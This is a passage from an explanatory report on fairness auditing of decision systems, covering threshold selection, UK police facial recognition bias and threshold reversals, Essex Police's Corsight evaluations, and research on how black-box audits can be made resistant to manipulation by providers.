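| 45 | 69% | 0.90 (0.89 to 0.92) | 1.26 (1.20 to 1.31) | Insufficient |
| 48 | 58% | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89) | 1.20 (1.17 to 1.24) | Pass |
| 50 | 50% | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.88) | 1.17 (1.14 to 1.21) | Pass |
| 52 | 42% | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.86) | 1.14 (1.12 to 1.17) | Pass |
| 55 | 31% | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.83) | 1.11 (1.09 to 1.13) | Insufficient |
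| 59 | 19% | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.79) | 1.07 (1.05 to 1.08) | Fail |

The system passes only at thresholds in a narrow band around the median. Below that band, the groups' rejection rates are too far apart, and above it, their selection rates are too far apart. With 1,000 applicants from each group instead of 10,000, the intervals would be about three times as wide and no threshold would pass. The strictest thresholds need the most data. At a threshold that selects the top 2%, a sample of 1,000 from each group would give an interval for the impact ratio from 0.33 to 1.15.

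Testing more thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. To limit this, the auditor can name a starting threshold in advance, move outwards from it one point at a time, and stop in each direction at the first threshold that doesn't pass. With 95% intervals, the chance of wrongly passing even one threshold then stays at about 5% or less, however many the auditor tests.

The written result should name both ends of the band and describe what happens outside it. For this example, it could read:

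> For this model version and these applicants, the system met both tolerances at every whole-number threshold from 48 to 52. The data were insufficient from 42 to 47 and from 53 to 58. The system failed from 30 to 41 and from 59 to 70. We did not test thresholds below 30 or above 70.

An employer that wants to interview the top 10% of its applicants needs a threshold of about 63. That is well inside the failing range, although the ratio on its New York audit would be 0.85.

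## A threshold reversed after a fairness test: facial recognition in British policing

In 2024 British police chiefs learned that their national face-matching software was biased, and they raised its threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The next month they put the threshold back because the software was giving detectives fewer leads. The public heard about this in December 2025, the same month the government published test results at five thresholds. Those results show roughly how much more bias the chiefs had accepted to get more leads.

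### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Detectives can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's CCTV, with these photographs, which is called retrospective facial recognition. Software from Cognitec scores each photograph for likeness to the picture and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator looks through them and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month and must treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

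A low threshold fills the list with strangers who look like the suspect, while a high one may leave it empty even if the suspect's photograph is in the database. A false match puts at risk someone whose photograph the police already hold and who may now become a suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity.

### A month at the higher threshold

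In 2022, tests by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, found that a newly updated algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but made more false matches for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on internal police documents.

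The Home Office then commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory shared draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs were told in September 2024 that searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under were more likely to return wrong matches, and ministers first heard about this in October.

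The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender.

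Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads the council's work on the database, later explained the decision in a statement quoted by the news site DESIblitz. She said the council had not taken it lightly and had acted to protect the public from people who could cause harm. She added that the council had reissued its training and guidance, and that she was confident these safeguards protected the public from the bias. Protecting the public is a serious reason, since a violent offender whom the police can't identify may attack again. How well the safeguards work depends on how well people check the software's suggestions.

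The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October. The Home Office published it on 4 December, 15 months after police chiefs had been told of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before publication. The ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this".

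### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, along with some police cadets under 18. The volunteers included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. The laboratory added their photographs to a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of these three ethnic groups.

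It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in the database and 3,914 for people whose photographs were not. The true positive rate here is the share of the first group of searches that returned the right person, and the false positive rate is the share of the second group that returned anyone.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold returns somebody even when the right person isn't in the database, so the laboratory repeated the analysis at five threshold settings.

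| Threshold | True positive rate (white / Asian / Black) | False positive rate, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.3% / 97.9% / 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% / 99.2% / 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% / 99.4% / 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% / 100.0% / 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
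| 0.70 | 99.7% / 100.0% / 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software still found Asian subjects more often than white ones, and white subjects more often than Black ones. These differences were statistically significant. Black men had the lowest true positive rate, at 83.0%. At 0.80 the true positive rates were almost equal, but the false positive rates differed widely. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 had rates between 2.2% and 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for older people.

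A threshold of 0.85, between the two, looks better than either. At that setting, the true positive rates for Black and white subjects differed by 0.1 percentage points, and the overall false positive rate was 0.2%, compared with 2.7% at 0.80. However, the overall true positive rate fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. The council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey report them, do not show whether the chiefs considered such a compromise.

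### What the forces lost

Fewer leads are a loss only to the extent that the missing ones were correct. Wilding and Boffey don't report how many were, but the laboratory's results allow a rough guess. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90, at which the software found 91.9% of true matches and made no false ones. If 14% of searches returned a match at that threshold, then about 15% of all searches were for someone in the database (14/0.919 is 15.2). At the old threshold, 56% of searches returned a match, but only about 15 of those 56 percentage points could be true leads. The other 41 would be false leads, and the forces would have lost about one true lead in twelve by raising the threshold.

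The real loss was probably greater, because the laboratory's volunteers posed for good photographs, whereas police often have a blurred still, and a poor image lowers the scores of true matches as well as false ones. The police could have settled the question by following up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed and counting how many were right.

The live database is also about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. Having no false positives among 180,000 images doesn't mean there would be none among 19 million. The mix of people is different too. The laboratory used equal numbers from six groups, but white men accounted for 69% of the arrests of people from those groups in the police figures it cites. The disparities in live searches could therefore be larger or smaller than those in the table.

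### A shrinking ratio and a growing gap

The false positive rates give two opposite answers to the question of whether a lower threshold is fairer.

| Threshold | Black rate ÷ white rate | Black rate − white rate | Extra false results per 1,000 searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | about 140 | 5.5 points | 55 |
| 0.75 | about 10 | 21.3 points | 213 |
| 0.70 | about 4 | 39.4 points | 394 |

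As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio shrinks from about 140 to about 4 because false results for white people grow faster in proportion than those for Black people, from almost nothing to more than one search in ten. The number of extra false results in searches for Black people still grows sevenfold. An official who wanted to defend a low threshold could present the smaller ratio as a huge improvement, even though the software is worse for both groups and the greater equality helps neither.

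For someone who might become a suspect, the gap is the more useful figure because it reflects the number of false results. The ratio is also useful because it stays the same when later checks remove the same share of errors in every group. If officers catch 95% of false matches in each group, the gap at a threshold of 0.80 falls from 5.5 points to about 0.3, but the ratio is still 140. Manual checks would even out the two groups' rates only if officers were better at spotting false matches of Black people, and nobody has shown that they are.

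The ratio of 140 is also much less certain than it looks. The laboratory reports a white rate of 0.04%, with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 0.04%. When a rate is an average over people, it equals its standard error if one person accounts for all the errors, so the entire white rate seems to come from one woman among the 168 white subjects. A second person like her would have cut the ratio to about 70 but hardly changed the gap in percentage points, which has a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 8.4.

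Wilding and Boffey's widely repeated figure, that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, has the same weakness. It comes from dividing 9.9% by 0.1%, and because the 0.1% is rounded, the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 66 to nearly 200. The disparity is real, but the rounded rates are too imprecise to support an exact multiple.

These rates are calculated per search, but the people at risk are those who appear in the results. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also examined who appeared as the top match in searches for people who weren't in the database. It weighted the searches to match the mix of people police arrest. Black and Asian people made up about 18% of those arrests but 56% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. Without a threshold, their share of false top matches was 37%.

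The laboratory also concludes from these calculations that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. Black women made up 37% of the false top matches when all six groups had equal numbers of searches at 0.70, but 9% when the searches followed the mix of arrests. That is still far more than their 1% share of arrests.

### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

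The laboratory tested whether differences in false positive rates were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.80, but not at 0.85, where it considered the differences too small to reach significance. The data don't support the conclusion that the software treats everyone equally at 0.85.

The published percentages imply about nine false positives at 0.85, of which about seven came from searches for Black women, two from searches for Asian men, and none from searches for white people. The pattern is the same as at 0.80, but there are too few cases to rule out chance. The laboratory searched for each volunteer about ten times, so the seven may have come from only two or three women whose faces happened to resemble others in the database.

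Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. Suppose that 5% of Black women and no white women have faces that would produce a false match at this threshold. About three of the 60 Black women in the test would be affected, and none of the 82 white women. But a standard test (Fisher's exact test) would call the difference significant at the 5% level only if at least four of the Black women were affected. The chance of that is about 35%, so the study would miss this difference nearly two times in three.

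Under the laboratory's criteria, a system can count as equitable if the variation between groups isn't statistically significant. This makes small studies easier to pass, because with ten people in each group almost any system would show no significant variation. Huang and Hooker's three verdicts for insurance prices avoid this problem because one of them is "insufficient information". That would be the verdict at a threshold of 0.85, where the system made no false matches for white women and had a false match rate of 1.2% for Black women. The next step would be to recruit more Black women for a larger test.

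The laboratory explains that it chose 401 people because a smaller group would have had less power to reveal differences at the accuracy it expected. The study easily detected the large differences at 0.80. Its sample size is a problem only when someone uses the study to show that a difference is absent.

### The Home Office's summary

The Home Office published its own summary alongside the laboratory's report. It said that the software, at "the operational setting used by police", returned the right match in over 99% of searches where one existed. It also said that in "a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results.

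Both statements are defensible, but neither gives a false positive rate, and the summary doesn't name the threshold setting. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Readers therefore can't tell which row of the laboratory's table applies, and the false positive rate for Black women could be anything from zero to 71.6%.

In the laboratory's test, the true positive rate was 91.9% at a threshold of 0.90, 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the summary's figure of "over 99%" comes from the same test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those settings, at least 9.9% of the laboratory's searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match, as did at least 4.0% of those for Asian people.

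"A limited set of circumstances" is a strange description, because those circumstances include searches for Asian people and Black women and, at thresholds of 0.75 and below, Black men too. The phrase is accurate in the sense that false matches of this kind arise only when the person isn't in the database, and some groups had very low rates. It would have been clearer to give the threshold and the rates for each group.

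Figures for later searches also suggest a lenient setting. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection findings reported in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). These searches may not all be comparable with the earlier ones, but 74% is much closer to the 56% before the threshold went up than to the 14% afterwards.

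### The checks that were supposed to catch mistakes

The police case for the lower threshold relied on human review. An operator and an investigating officer must each check a suggested match, and officers must find other evidence before they act. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had told the council of no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database. Nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

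Human operators have difficulty spotting false matches. The software picks out the faces that look most like the suspect's from 19 million photographs, so any false matches that operators see are likely to be good lookalikes. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a case in which Thames Valley Police told a man that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force nevertheless concluded that it had not racially profiled him, because officers had assessed the images themselves. If so, the officers repeated the software's mistake.

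When the Home Office published the laboratory's findings, it had already asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to inspect police use of these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025 the inspectorate had itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

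The police inspectors' report on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) came out in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, says some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found blurred search images, some with several faces, and custody photographs that forces should have deleted.

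This is the best evidence on whether the manual checks justified the lower threshold, and it considerably weakens the chiefs' case. The training they had reissued to protect people from the bias had not reached everyone who acted on the results. The inspectors describe a risk of wrongful arrest, but the published accounts give no count of people harmed by the bias. Such a count would be hard to make because, according to CaraComp, police didn't always log their use of the software. The inspectors also asked for a clearer legal framework, days after the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog.

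The Home Office's lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm. In December 2025 it said that it had bought a new one and had it independently tested, that operational testing would start early in 2026, and that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected it to be in operation in 2026. But the inspectors still found that the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the replacement was probably not yet in use when they inspected. The Home Office's claim covers only certain settings, and forces that found the old algorithm's fairer setting unhelpful might object to those settings too.

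### Essex borrows a threshold

Essex Police uses live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. In an equality assessment, the force said it would set the threshold for an alert "at 0.6 or above" so that false positive rates would be fair to every group.

That figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Essex uses software from another company, Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch spotted the mismatch. Each algorithm has its own scale of scores, so a threshold's fairness in NeoFace is no evidence that it is fair in Corsight's software. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition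 assessment* found inconsistencies and poor methodology elsewhere in the document.

Essex then commissioned a test of its own system. Researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It was more likely to recognise men than women and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said that offenders passing facial recognition cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

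The system misidentified only six people. Four of them were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If errors were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The researchers considered chance alone an unlikely explanation, which is fair, though six cases are weak evidence for any conclusion.

The force last used the cameras on 26 August 2025 and paused their use after receiving this study. A second evaluation, from the National Physical Laboratory, followed three months after the first. The Home Office had recommended this second evaluation to find the threshold that would best reduce the bias, according to the force's ethics committee notes, published by the Essex data body ecda.

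### Two evaluations of one system

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in 2022. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. The rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

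One study found that the software recognised Black men more often than white men, and the other found that it recognised Black people more often than others. The studies differ over whether chance could explain the gap, although press reports and the police presented this as a disagreement about bias. The second study included 51 Black men and 86 white men, and a cautious calculation that treats each man as one observation gives an interval of about −2 to 18 points for the 8-point difference. That interval is compatible with no bias and with twice the bias observed, so the second study doesn't refute the first.

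The larger disagreement is between recognition rates of 50.7% and 89% at the same threshold. Filming conditions may explain part of it. The laboratory's video came from bright, sunny days. Even so, the rate ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and date, which is slightly more than it varied between demographic groups. An auditor who tested the system in only one street could therefore get a misleading figure for every group.

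With a watchlist of 18,000 images, the laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. At 50, the differences in false alerts were statistically significant, and the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people, above the limit suggested in police guidance. At 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers set off a false alert. None was white, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

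Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force chose its threshold. Professor Paul Taylor, the national police scientific adviser, said the results didn't support going above 55, because the cameras would miss too many offenders, and advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need. A threshold of 51 was possible, but he thought that 1.7% more identifications might not be worth 0.23% more false alarms. Essex settled on 55. This procedure is much better than borrowing a number from another company's test.

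Essex Police is less careful in describing the evidence. It states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". But the Cambridge researchers had noted that four of the six people misidentified were Black, and the laboratory had found significant differences in false alerts at thresholds of 50 and below. The force could truthfully have said that false alerts were rare at a threshold of 55 and that the studies had too few of them to compare groups.

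Essex resumed its deployments in April 2026. A company announcement reported 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. A count of false matches doesn't measure who the cameras correctly recognise, which was the subject of the Cambridge study's main finding.

### Knowledge and motive

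The police chiefs knowingly accepted more bias in return for more possible matches when they lowered the threshold. Their documents record the bias, the higher threshold that had reduced it and the leads lost at that setting.

Police chiefs can accept a disparity without wanting one, and every reason in the documents that Wilding and Boffey quote is about finding suspects, as is Blakeman's later explanation. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He was criticising the chiefs' priorities, so his point holds even if they wished the software were fair. Public bodies in Britain also have a legal duty to give due regard to equality, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

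The laboratory's results remained true after the police chiefs reversed the threshold change. This case differs from an ordinary post-audit threshold shift, in which an operator passes a test at one setting and then moves to another, because here the test found bias and the operator returned to the setting it had used before. The laboratory's table probably covers that setting, but outsiders can't look up the result without knowing the threshold.

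Whether officials deceived anyone depends on what they told other people. In its December 2025 summary, the Home Office said that it and the police had acted on the findings, citing the new algorithm and the reissued training. Those actions were real, but the summary left out that the police had also tried a higher threshold, found that it reduced the bias, and abandoned it. Readers would have wanted to know that, but the omission doesn't show whether anyone decided to hide it. The failure to tell the ICO may also have been concealment, or each organisation may have assumed that another would do it.

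There is less reason to suspect the Essex force, because it stopped using its cameras while it waited for a second evaluation and published both results. Asking for another evaluation after an unfavourable one can still be a way to seek a better result. The force's borrowed threshold looks more like carelessness, since anyone could find the error by comparing the names of the two products.

For the national database, the minutes of the council's meetings would be better evidence of motive than another test of the software. They might show whether the chiefs saw results for a threshold between the two they tried, whether anyone asked how many of the lost leads had been correct, and who decided not to tell the regulator.

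## Tying the live system to the one that was audited

Essex Police says its cameras run at a threshold of 55, and the Home Office won't disclose the setting for the national database. Outsiders can't check the setting in either case. An employer's audit report has the same weakness. Its figures hold for one deployed configuration (the model version, threshold and surrounding rules that produce live decisions), and readers have to trust that the employer still uses it.

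### What a black-box audit can guarantee

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the system's answers to inputs the auditor chooses. With enough random inputs, those answers give a good estimate of the disparity on the day of the audit. Yan and Zhang asked whether those answers could also limit what the company does afterwards.

One approach treats the audit as a game in which the company may later switch to any system that still gives the recorded answers, because the auditor can repeat the questions and would notice a different answer. The auditor wants to know how much the true disparity could change while those answers stay the same.

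Let S be the inputs, h the audited system, and μ(h) its true disparity, here the difference between two groups' selection rates. The auditor reports an estimate m. The audit is "manipulation-proof" to within ε if

|μ(h′) − m| ≤ ε for every possible system h′ that gives the same answers as h on S

Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, so only models of that type count as possible. They also assume that the auditor knows the make-up of the population, so the system is the only unknown.

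### Seven questions about one threshold

The simplest system has a score from 0 to 100 and a single threshold. Suppose the scores are whole numbers and the company interviews everyone who scores 60 or above, but the auditor doesn't know the threshold. The auditor can find it by halving the range of possible thresholds with each question.

| Query | Score submitted | Answer | Thresholds still possible |
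| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | Reject | 51 to 101 |
| 2 | 75 | Interview | 51 to 75 |
| 3 | 63 | Interview | 51 to 63 |
| 4 | 57 | Reject | 58 to 63 |
| 5 | 60 | Interview | 58 to 60 |
| 6 | 58 | Reject | 59 or 60 |
| 7 | 59 | Reject | 60 |

There are 102 possible thresholds, from 0, which admits everyone, to 101, which admits no one. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, so seven queries are always enough to find the threshold if each query is chosen using the earlier answers. Seven evenly spaced queries chosen in advance would only narrow it to a 12.5-point range.

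Once the search is over, the auditor needs only the answers for 59 and 60. If the company raises the threshold to 70 and the auditor submits a 60 again, the rejection contradicts the record. With decimal scores, the threshold could be anywhere above 59 and up to 60, so the company could move it by less than a point unnoticed, but this would hardly change the impact ratio. If scores follow bell curves with means of 51 and 49 and a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier threshold sweep, the ratio is 0.75 at 59 and 0.74 at 60, compared with 0.62 at 70.

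The guarantee holds only if the auditor knows what score each test application receives. The same threshold must also apply to everyone, since separate thresholds for men and women would take 14 queries to find. The scoring software must stay the same, because a new version might give an old application a different score. Finally, the auditor must repeat the question, since a change can be detected only by comparing new answers with earlier ones.

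Yan and Zhang extend the idea to rules that add up several weighted features. For some well-behaved populations, the number of queries needed to learn such a rule grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. For models in general, they proved that finding the best set of queries, even approximately, is computationally intractable, so they also offer a randomised method that is practical for some models.

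### Why flexible models are harder to pin down

A threshold rule is easy to infer from its decisions because each one reveals many others. If an applicant who scores 60 gets an interview, so does one who scores 80. A flexible model can treat two similar applicants differently, so its decision on one may reveal nothing about the other.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software selects 500 of each. The auditor checks its decisions on 100 random men and 100 random women and finds that the software selects half of each group. This estimates the gap in selection rates to within about 13 percentage points. Suppose the company could then switch to any rule that reproduces those 200 decisions. The new rule must select the same 50 audited men and reject the other 50, but it could do anything with the remaining 900, so it could select between 50 and 950 men. The same is true for women.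 The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 90 points in men's favour to 90 points in women's favour.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved the general result. If the company can use any rule at all, the width of the range of possible gaps is

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

In the example, this is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 points. The formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asks about, so no method of choosing them can beat a random sample of the same size. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know what type of model the company uses, because any rule is then possible. Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can fit any set of answers of reasonable size while remaining accurate elsewhere, as many large models can.

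They also ran experiments with four types of model and 500 combinations of settings, auditing a random 10% of each of three datasets. On data about the incomes of 22,268 people, the gap could move only slightly with simple linear models, but across almost its whole range with the most flexible models. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely enough to be hard to audit. The effect was weaker on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants.

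These ranges cover every outcome consistent with the recorded answers, including ones a company is unlikely to produce. To reach the extreme, the company would need a rule that reproduced the recorded answers for the audited cases and sorted everyone else by sex, which would be useless to an employer that wanted good staff.

### How much a limited audit leaves open

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company could worsen a disparity after an audit of a given size. Suppose the software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a gap of 10 points. To widen the gap, the company would have to select some of the 500 rejected men or reject some of the 400 selected women. That makes N = 900 decisions it could change. If the auditor records B of those decisions, the company can still change the rest, so

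possible increase in the gap ≥ (N − B)/(size of the larger group)

When the groups are the same size, as here, this is the exact increase available to a company that can use any rule. To get the full benefit of B queries, however, the auditor would have to query only people among the 900, which requires knowing the company's decisions beforehand. On average, only 45% of a random sample would be among the 900. The table applies the same reasoning to both kinds of sample.

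| People audited, out of 2,000 | Possible increase, best sample | Possible increase, random sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 80 points | 85.5 points |
| 500 | 40 points | 67.5 points |
| 900 | 0 points | 49.5 points |
| 1,800 | 0 points | 9 points |

A sample of only rejected men and selected women would also give an absurd estimate of the gap, so Verma and colleagues considered an auditor whose sample must estimate it accurately as well. With 50 men, 50 women and a tolerance of 5 points, their formula gives a possible increase of about 84 points instead of 80, because the auditor has to use some queries on people whose decisions the company has no reason to change. But the formula doesn't account for the gap's direction. The sample that produces this result would show women 15 points ahead when men are 10 points ahead. If the sample must also show the right direction, the figure rises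 to about 85, almost the same as for a random sample.

Real models gave the company much less freedom. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased model of the same type that agreed with the recorded answers. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the company could hardly move the gap once the audit covered more than about 50 people. On student data, choosing people close to the model's decision boundary left the company less room than random sampling did, especially for neural networks. An auditor may therefore gain more by establishing the type of model than by asking more questions, though the company's own description of the model helps only if it is true.

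### Checking that the answers are genuine

All of these calculations assume genuine answers, but a provider may answer an auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones. An auditor can look for signs of this by submitting cases whose correct answers it already knows.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* analyses an auditor with a private set of such cases. The auditor counts how often the provider's answers differ from the correct ones and suspects manipulation if the count is too high. The cases have to stay private because a provider that knows what the auditor will accept as plausible can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. If the auditor relies on a well-known public dataset, this check therefore gives no protection against a provider determined to deceive.

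Even a private set has limits, because an honest company's model also makes mistakes. Suppose it gets 15% of cases wrong, and the auditor allows 20% to avoid false accusations. In a test with 500 people from each group, a dishonest company with the same model could add 50 deliberate errors, enough to change the gap between the groups by ten points. The check also fails if the correct answers show no disparity, because the provider can then make its answers look equal without making them less plausible.

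The researchers simulated audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. Some models used US census data to predict whether people in Minnesota had jobs, and others recognised features in photographs of celebrities. In one of the four settings, smile recognition, the disparity a provider could hide fell to zero as audits grew. Good models rarely get smiles wrong, so the auditor could set a strict limit. In the other three settings, a provider could still hide some disparity even in large audits. An auditor should therefore find out how accurate honest models are before relying on this check.

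### Hiding the questions

Another approach is to keep the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will check. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, the auditor and the provider agree on a long list of cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

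Among the selected cases are some check items, whose genuine answers the auditor has obtained independently, for instance by using the provider's public service. A mismatch on any of them exposes the manipulation. If the provider has altered m of n answers, and each of k check items has a probability q of going unrecognised, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

In the simulation comparing racial groups in COMPAS data, a provider trying to hide half of its disparity altered 39 of 1,389 answers in a conventional audit and 156 of 2,778 in the oblivious audit. With q at 0.8 and 50 check items, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%.

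Part of this improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. The simulated provider didn't know which cases would count, so it removed the whole disparity on the long list to be reasonably sure of passing. A less cautious provider would alter fewer answers and trigger fewer check items, but it would fail the fairness test more often.

The method was much weaker on a dataset of social media posts used to study hate speech. The disparity between language groups was only 0.8 percentage points, and the smaller group made up about 8% of the posts. The provider could hide half the disparity with so few changes that 50 check items caught the provider only 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% in a conventional audit. By the same formula, a 90% chance of detection would require about 4,000 check items.

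Retrieval was fast, taking about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. But the provider can still prepare its answers to the agreed list, and the commitment covers only those answers. A company could pass an oblivious audit honestly and raise its threshold the next day.

Several auditors could also pool results from private queries that the provider can't tell apart from ordinary use. However, one dishonest auditor could then make an unfair system look fair by inventing figures, as Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*. Their method gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. In tests with two language models, it reduced average error by up to 78% compared with no defence, though nearly fair systems remained hardest to judge correctly.

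### Reading the code: the pymetrics audit

Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. An early example of greater access is the audit of pymetrics, the vendor that assesses job applicants through online games. In the summer of 2020, researchers from Northeastern University checked whether its software properly applied the four-fifths rule before releasing a model, as the company claimed. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that it did.

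pymetrics paid for the audit. The *Sponsored Research Agreement* names the company as sponsor, and *Algorithm Audits*, the auditors' page about the project, explains that the money went to the university to support the audit team. The university received all of it before the auditors delivered their findings, and the payments didn't depend on the result. The auditors could publish criticism after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They also published the contract and budget, and kept their planned tests secret from the company. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, also described the work in a paper whose eight authors included four pymetrics employees. The financial safeguards were good, but a reader could reasonably regard the joint paper as a sign of a closer relationship than a regulator would have.

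The company gave the auditors its source code, internal documents and eight of the notebooks its data scientists use to build models, including one blank template and seven from client work. The auditors fed the software deliberately biased data to see whether it would release an unfair model. It never did, because every route through the code led to the fairness test. They also confirmed that the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. They could not have established either point so directly in a black-box audit.

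The contract limited what this result could show. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They didn't investigate whether the games predict job performance, and their findings don't cover models that pymetrics customised for particular clients. They assumed the company had shown them the code it really used. They watched an employee build and deploy a model with the same process, which is some evidence for this, but they had no way to check later models.

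The fairness test also used fixed thresholds. According to the company's documentation, it tested each model at the 50th and 70th percentiles, the cutoffs that separate recommended applicants from the rest. An employer could apply a stricter cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread, with means 0.15 standard deviations apart. The impact ratio is 0.89 at the median and 0.84 for the top 30%, so the model passes at both thresholds, but it would fail for the top 10%, where the ratio is 0.77.

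The test measured disparity among people who had already played the games and stated their race and sex, but an employer's applicants may be quite different. This could help explain the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found when they examined pymetrics positions separately. The auditors may still have read the code correctly, since software can apply a test correctly to one group of people and still produce a disparity in another.

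### Sealing the model and threshold together

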